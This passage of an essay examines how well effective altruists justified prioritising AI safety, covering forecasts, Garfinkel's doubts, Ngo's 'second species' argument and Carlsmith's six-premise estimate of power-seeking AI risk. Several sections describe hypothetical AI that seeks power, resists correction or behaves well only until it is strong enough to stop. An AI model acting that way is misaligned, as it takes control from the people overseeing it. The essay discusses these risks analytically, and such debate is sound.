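The most useful part of the review for Ngo's question may be Alexander's admission that none of this had occurred to him when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014. Commenters pointed out that people had been discussing "tool AI" for years, and Alexander said he had read some of those discussions without really understanding them. His oversight is an example of a blind spot that readers of the same book could share, though one careful reader's oversight proves little about a whole movement.

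### Forecasts and near misses

Griffes also suggested two sources about how soon powerful AI might arrive. The Median Group, a research group that Griffes believed was sceptical of near-term AGI, had listed the major technical insights in the history of AI. Users of its model guess what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model projects the rest at the same steady rate. For example, if half of them had arrived in the 74 years from 1945 to 2019, the other half would take until 2093.

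In a later review of forecasts, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reported a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030 and 15% by 2100 under the insights model. Epoch's staff did not find the model very convincing, and gave it 3% of the total weight across five models. One weakness is that it assumes insights come at a steady rate, when they could get harder to find, or come faster as more people look for them.

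The other source, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), supported the opposite conclusion. It found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only sevenfold growth. OpenAI concluded that work on safety and misuse should start immediately, because even a reasonable chance of rapid progress justified it. The growth later continued at a slower rate. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with roughly tenfold a year in OpenAI's analysis.

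Griffes classed the Median Group's work as type B. But neither source addresses whether the arguments for danger are credible, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't show what it will do. The sources matter more for choosing a cause than for Ngo's count, because Kaufman and others thought the value of early safety work depended on how near AGI was.

The last suggestion came in December 2021, when a user called Question Mark mentioned Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses. On his site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argued that an AI with almost the right values could cause much more suffering than one with no interest in human values. An AI built only to make paperclips has little reason to create minds, while one built to fill the universe with happy creatures might create them and get happiness slightly wrong. In an extreme case, an error could reverse the AI's goal, so that it tried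 to produce whatever people most wanted to avoid.

If nobody did any alignment research, the risk of a near miss would be close to zero, and perfect research would bring it back to zero. Between those extremes the risk rises and then falls, so more research could make things worse or better depending on where we are on the curve. Tomasik did not think it obvious that near-miss AIs would cause more suffering overall than other kinds. He suggested more research on avoiding near misses, which is more a reason to choose AI work carefully than to leave the field. Question Mark added that Tomasik had estimated a chance of around 38% that MIRI was actively harmful.

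All five works were public. The table sorts them by Ngo's other criteria. The entries on motivation are partly guesses, since few of the works explain why their authors wrote them.

| Work | Type | Motivated by EA? | Bearing on the priority of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinding | A | Yes | Questions it directly |
| Median Group | B according to Griffes, arguably neither | Unclear | Makes it look less urgent |
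| OpenAI | Neither | Probably not | Makes it look more urgent |
| Slate Star Codex | A | Partly at most | Questions the classic arguments, without a verdict |
| Reducing Suffering | A | Probably | Treats AI as important, but questions some alignment research |

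## What was written afterwards, 2019 to 2026

Members of the movement continued to complain that EA had put more into AI than its published analysis could support. Around November 2019, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that 80,000 Hours' main advice page had narrowed to recruiting people for AI safety. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that only two of its nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety. In 2020, a former organiser of the movement's London group searched its research organisations' plans for work that compared causes, and gave the movement a score of 28%.

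### Garfinkel's interview

In a long interview with 80,000 Hours, published on 9 July 2020, Garfinkel said he had found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first encountered them but now had a number of doubts. He didn't think the newer arguments were ready to replace them, because many amounted to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". If the whole case had rested on those posts, he would not have felt comfortable advocating that millions of dollars go into the field or that large numbers of people change careers.

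One argument Garfinkel criticised was that a very capable machine will probably seek power because most possible goals would give it a reason to. He thought that counting possibilities was a poor way to predict a technology. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because engineers don't choose designs at random. The risk depends on whether the process that produces the machine favours harmless designs. This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that AI training favours harmless goals, and an engineer can see an open window much more easily than a bad goal.

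In an online question session after the interview, Garfinkel gave the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. Its designers would notice their mistake well before the robot learned to open doors, and so long before it could take over the world. For a catastrophe to happen anyway, promising training methods would have to keep producing murderous systems, and people would have to be unable to notice until it was too late. He was sceptical of both. But the robot is too simple to hide anything, so we can learn little from it about an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop.

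He still supported the field's growth, but he objected to people who treated AI as so much more important than any other problem that anyone doing good work elsewhere should switch to it.

A participant asked whether the trouble was that nobody had examined the arguments properly or that everyone had deferred to everyone else. Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", but wasn't sure what. He remembered a time when longtermists wondered whether to encourage people to start PhDs in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. He warned that he might be exaggerating. Max Daniel, another participant, mostly didn't recognise the description, though he too had seen a fair amount of unhealthy deference. Rohin Shah's experience was closer to Garfinkel's. These memories come from people in overlapping circles, so they can't establish how common deference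 was.

Wei Dai objected to Garfinkel's suggestion that people had failed to notice problems with the classic arguments until recently, saying that LessWrong users had noticed many of them and linking to four examples. Garfinkel agreed that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. But he thought many people had changed their minds only in the previous two or three years, partly because of a 2018 post by Paul Christiano against the idea of a sudden leap in AI ability, and he saw no clear reason why somebody couldn't have written that post in the mid-2000s. If both were right, part of the problem was that few people absorbed the good criticism that existed, which Ngo's count of published work would not detect.

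### Ngo's remark of December 2020

Ngo made his own criticism at the end of an argument about a different cause. On 15 December 2020, in *richard_ngo's Quick takes*, Ngo (2020) asked whether anyone had made a compelling case that GiveWell's recommended charities did more good per dollar than, say, a typical climate charity or the US Democratic Party. Alex Gordon-Brown, another forum user, argued with him for two weeks and changed his mind on several points. Gordon-Brown said that Open Philanthropy had looked for better options and found GiveWell's charities surprisingly hard to beat. He conceded that few of the people who recommended those charities did so because of this evidence, so it was something of a "happy coincidence" that the evidence supported them.

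In his summary on 28 December, Ngo added that the two had briefly discussed AI safety, and that he was "quite concerned about a lack of justification" for many of the claims EAs made about it. He didn't say which claims, but hoped to address the matter elsewhere.

One sentence without examples is not much evidence about AI safety, though the discussion around it shows how hard it is to judge from inside a movement what its members have checked. Ngo concluded that he had overestimated how well his own circle represented EA and how well he understood its history, and he could have made the same mistake about the AI case. But when he read a sample of Open Philanthropy's calculations in January 2021, he found them much rougher than he had expected and no longer thought they were strong evidence for GiveWell's charities.

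### Ngo's own version of the case

By then Ngo had tried to supply some of the missing justification himself in *AGI safety from first principles*, which he published on 28 September 2020. He wrote it because he thought the early arguments were less relevant to modern machine learning and the recent ones were "scattered and brief". Garfinkel had made nearly the same complaint in July. Ngo first meant to summarise other people's views, but the report grew into a statement of his own.

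He called its central idea the "second species" argument. It is close to the last item on his January 2019 list, that humans could lose control of their future to more intelligent machines. In *AGI safety from first principles* Ngo argued that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all four of the following:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
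2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

For the first step, Ngo distinguished AI that learns each task separately from AI that picks up general skills and then, like people, needs little data for a new task. The second kind could master jobs that offer few examples to learn from, such as running a company. Once such an AI reached human level, people could make many copies of it, and the copies could learn from one another and help improve their own training.

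The second step replaces a weak part of the older case, which treated an intelligent machine as maximising a measure of value. Ngo thought this did not show that real systems would pursue goals in the relevant sense. He described a system as more goal-directed the more it plans, evaluates its plans by their consequences and gives weight to distant or long-term effects. Training might reward these traits because they are useful for intellectual work.

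The argument for the third step is that the tools for shaping an AI's goals are crude. People can't always recognise good behaviour, and the same training data may fit several different goals. Whether the fourth step follows depends on how fast AI improves, how well people understand and constrain it, and how well they cooperate.

Ngo was most confident in the first step, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, assuming each time that the earlier steps were true. He admitted that he might have relied too much on analogies with humans when reasoning about AI goals. In a footnote to the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he warned against arguing that the stakes would make AI safety a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. He thought that if the chance were that low, researchers probably had some basic confusions to clear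 up before they could do useful technical work.

Ngo now considered further analysis of the core ideas "more valuable and neglected than technical AGI safety research", and had left full-time technical work for a PhD to do it. The report had first circulated as a private Google document. He published most of the substantive comments on it in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, so outsiders could read objections that usually stay among a writer's friends.

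### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy completed a longer report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which also gave a numerical estimate of the risk. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

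Carlsmith worried that an AI with bad goals would actively resist correction, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He did not rely on a sudden leap in ability, on machines that rapidly improve themselves or on one system taking over the world alone. He was also more careful than most with the comparison between species. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, which complicates the common claim that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands because humans are more intelligent. People will also decide a good deal about how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did not steer human evolution.

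He split the argument into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the whole. His own result was about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable". Thirteen months later, in May 2022, he raised it to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders and critics to review the draft, including Garfinkel and several academic philosophers. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve reviews, some of them added later, and a summary of the reviewers' probabilities. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave 3.5%, and Nate Soares of MIRI, who used fewer steps, gave more than 77%.

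| Premise | Tarsney | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 55% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | No separate figure |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 50% | 95% |
| Some seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 95% for the last three together |
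| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 50% | Included above |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 80% | Included above |
| **Whole argument** | **3.5%** | **Over 77%** |

The largest gap is in the last three rows, where Tarsney's figures multiply to 16% and Soares's to 95%. Tarsney was more hopeful about avoiding serious failures, and thought it possible that in some of these scenarios people ought to have given the machines power anyway.

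Some of the gap may come from the method, since splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the estimate, as in Vinding's eight-step calculation. Soares thought the case for survival should be the one with many steps, because survival requires several things to go right. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Soares nevertheless called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned". Careful readers of the same argument could evidently reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty. But anyone can now see where they disagree, which wasn't possible when people only reported how worried they were.

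Both reports are public type A work. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also clearly meets Ngo's third condition, because it was part of a project, which it calls "Worldview Investigations", in which Open Philanthropy examined its own assumptions. The views in it are Carlsmith's own. Whether Ngo's report meets the condition is less clear. He shared it on the movement's forum, but said he wrote it out of his own dissatisfaction. Carlsmith wrote that Ngo's report was probably the existing analysis most similar to his own. He also cited Ngo's 2019 writing, most likely the January list, among suggestions that the arguments had drifted, and replied that for him the basic worry had stayed much the same.

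Carlsmith said he would not discuss what people could do about the risk or how that compared with work on other problems. 80,000 Hours compares causes by scale, solvability and neglectedness, and he estimated only part of the problem's scale. A reader who accepted his 10% estimate would need a separate argument for moving money from malaria to AI.

EA funders later offered money for challenges to their views on AI, through prizes the FTX Future Fund announced in 2022 and an essay contest Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. Other researchers could also test Carlsmith's premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) distinguished similar claims within them, such as the claim that AI systems will pursue goals over long periods and the claim that they will know they are in training.

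### The argument over evidence in 2026

Some members still thought that the case lacked evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, objected that people treated a story's plausibility as a reason to expect it to happen, built forecasting models from guesses, and used evidence for one thing as evidence for another, such as treating progress on programming tasks as a sign of progress in everything. Its main example was *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within a year. The writer used "evidence" to mean scientific results that survive scrutiny and replication, and thought that AI risk was neither important, neglected nor tractable.

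A commenter replied that no such burden of proof exists when people have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice and better evidence for one cause doesn't mean it does more good. The writer answered that the alternative to funding AI safety was funding a cause with solid evidence behind it, not doing nothing. The commenter conceded that people should discount uncertain estimates and that many advocates of AI safety don't discount them enough, but said the result could favor either cause.

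An invented example shows why. Suppose that causes typically differ in value by about a factor of ten. A rough estimate puts AI safety at 1,000 times the average cause, and a careful one puts a health programme at 10 times. Write these as powers of ten, so AI gets 3 and health gets 1. With a normal distribution, the standard correction is

corrected estimate = raw estimate × 1 / (1 + e²),

where e is the typical error, also in powers of ten. If the AI estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 (e = 2), it shrinks to 0.6, or about 4 times the average. If the health estimate has an error of only half a power of ten, it shrinks to 0.8, or about 6 times, and health wins. But if the AI estimate is typically wrong by only a factor of ten (e = 1), it shrinks to 1.5, or about 32 times, and AI wins easily. The writer and the commenter were really disagreeing about the size of e, and neither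 had a way to measure it.

*AI 2027* made predictions that people could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. By July their preliminary estimate was 75%. They were grading a scenario they had helped write, but their estimates suggest that it was only modestly too fast, though critics had dismissed it as science fiction.

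### Being right about progress

The journalist Dylan Matthews drew a much more favourable conclusion in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026), published on 15 April 2026. After an EA conference in 2015, he had written in Vox that the movement risked losing itself in speculation about a technology that didn't exist. He now thought it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He was not a neutral judge, because by 2026 he worked for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, but he was admitting his own error in public.

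Much of Matthews's scepticism had been what Ngo called type B reasoning. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. They weren't, but mostly because they hadn't seen what was coming. His new rule, to trust the people who predicted rapid progress, is also type B reasoning, but it relies on people with a better record. He added that his mistake had not been failing to share their exact views about the danger, on which they disagreed with one another.

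Forum readers were less sure about what the early worriers had achieved. One accepted that they had been right about progress but doubted that their work had made AI safer. Another thought they might have caused the race between AI companies to start earlier. A third credited the movement with helping to build safety institutes and independent testing groups.

On 24 October, Todd (2026) provided more systematic evidence by scoring 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would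 solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by this point.

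The mathematical results address part of the January post's complaint, because developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark but not on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. They are weaker evidence about work that, unlike mathematics and programming, a computer can't easily check.

None of this shows that effective altruists had analysed AI safety thoroughly by 2019. The forecasts Todd scored date from late 2024 onwards and concern what AI can do and how much money it makes. They bear mainly on the first premise of Carlsmith's argument. If Tarsney became certain of that premise and changed nothing else, his total would rise only from 3.5% to 6.4%. The forecasts also did not test whether safety research helps, which someone choosing between causes also needs to know.

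Even a correct conclusion is only weak evidence of how a group reached it. In the earlier example, twenty people are each right 70% of the time on their own. If they all investigate independently and vote, with a coin toss for ties, the group is right about 97% of the time. If the other nineteen copy the first person, the group is still right 70% of the time. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely, and then learned that the group had been right, should raise the probability that its members had investigated from 50% to only about 58%.
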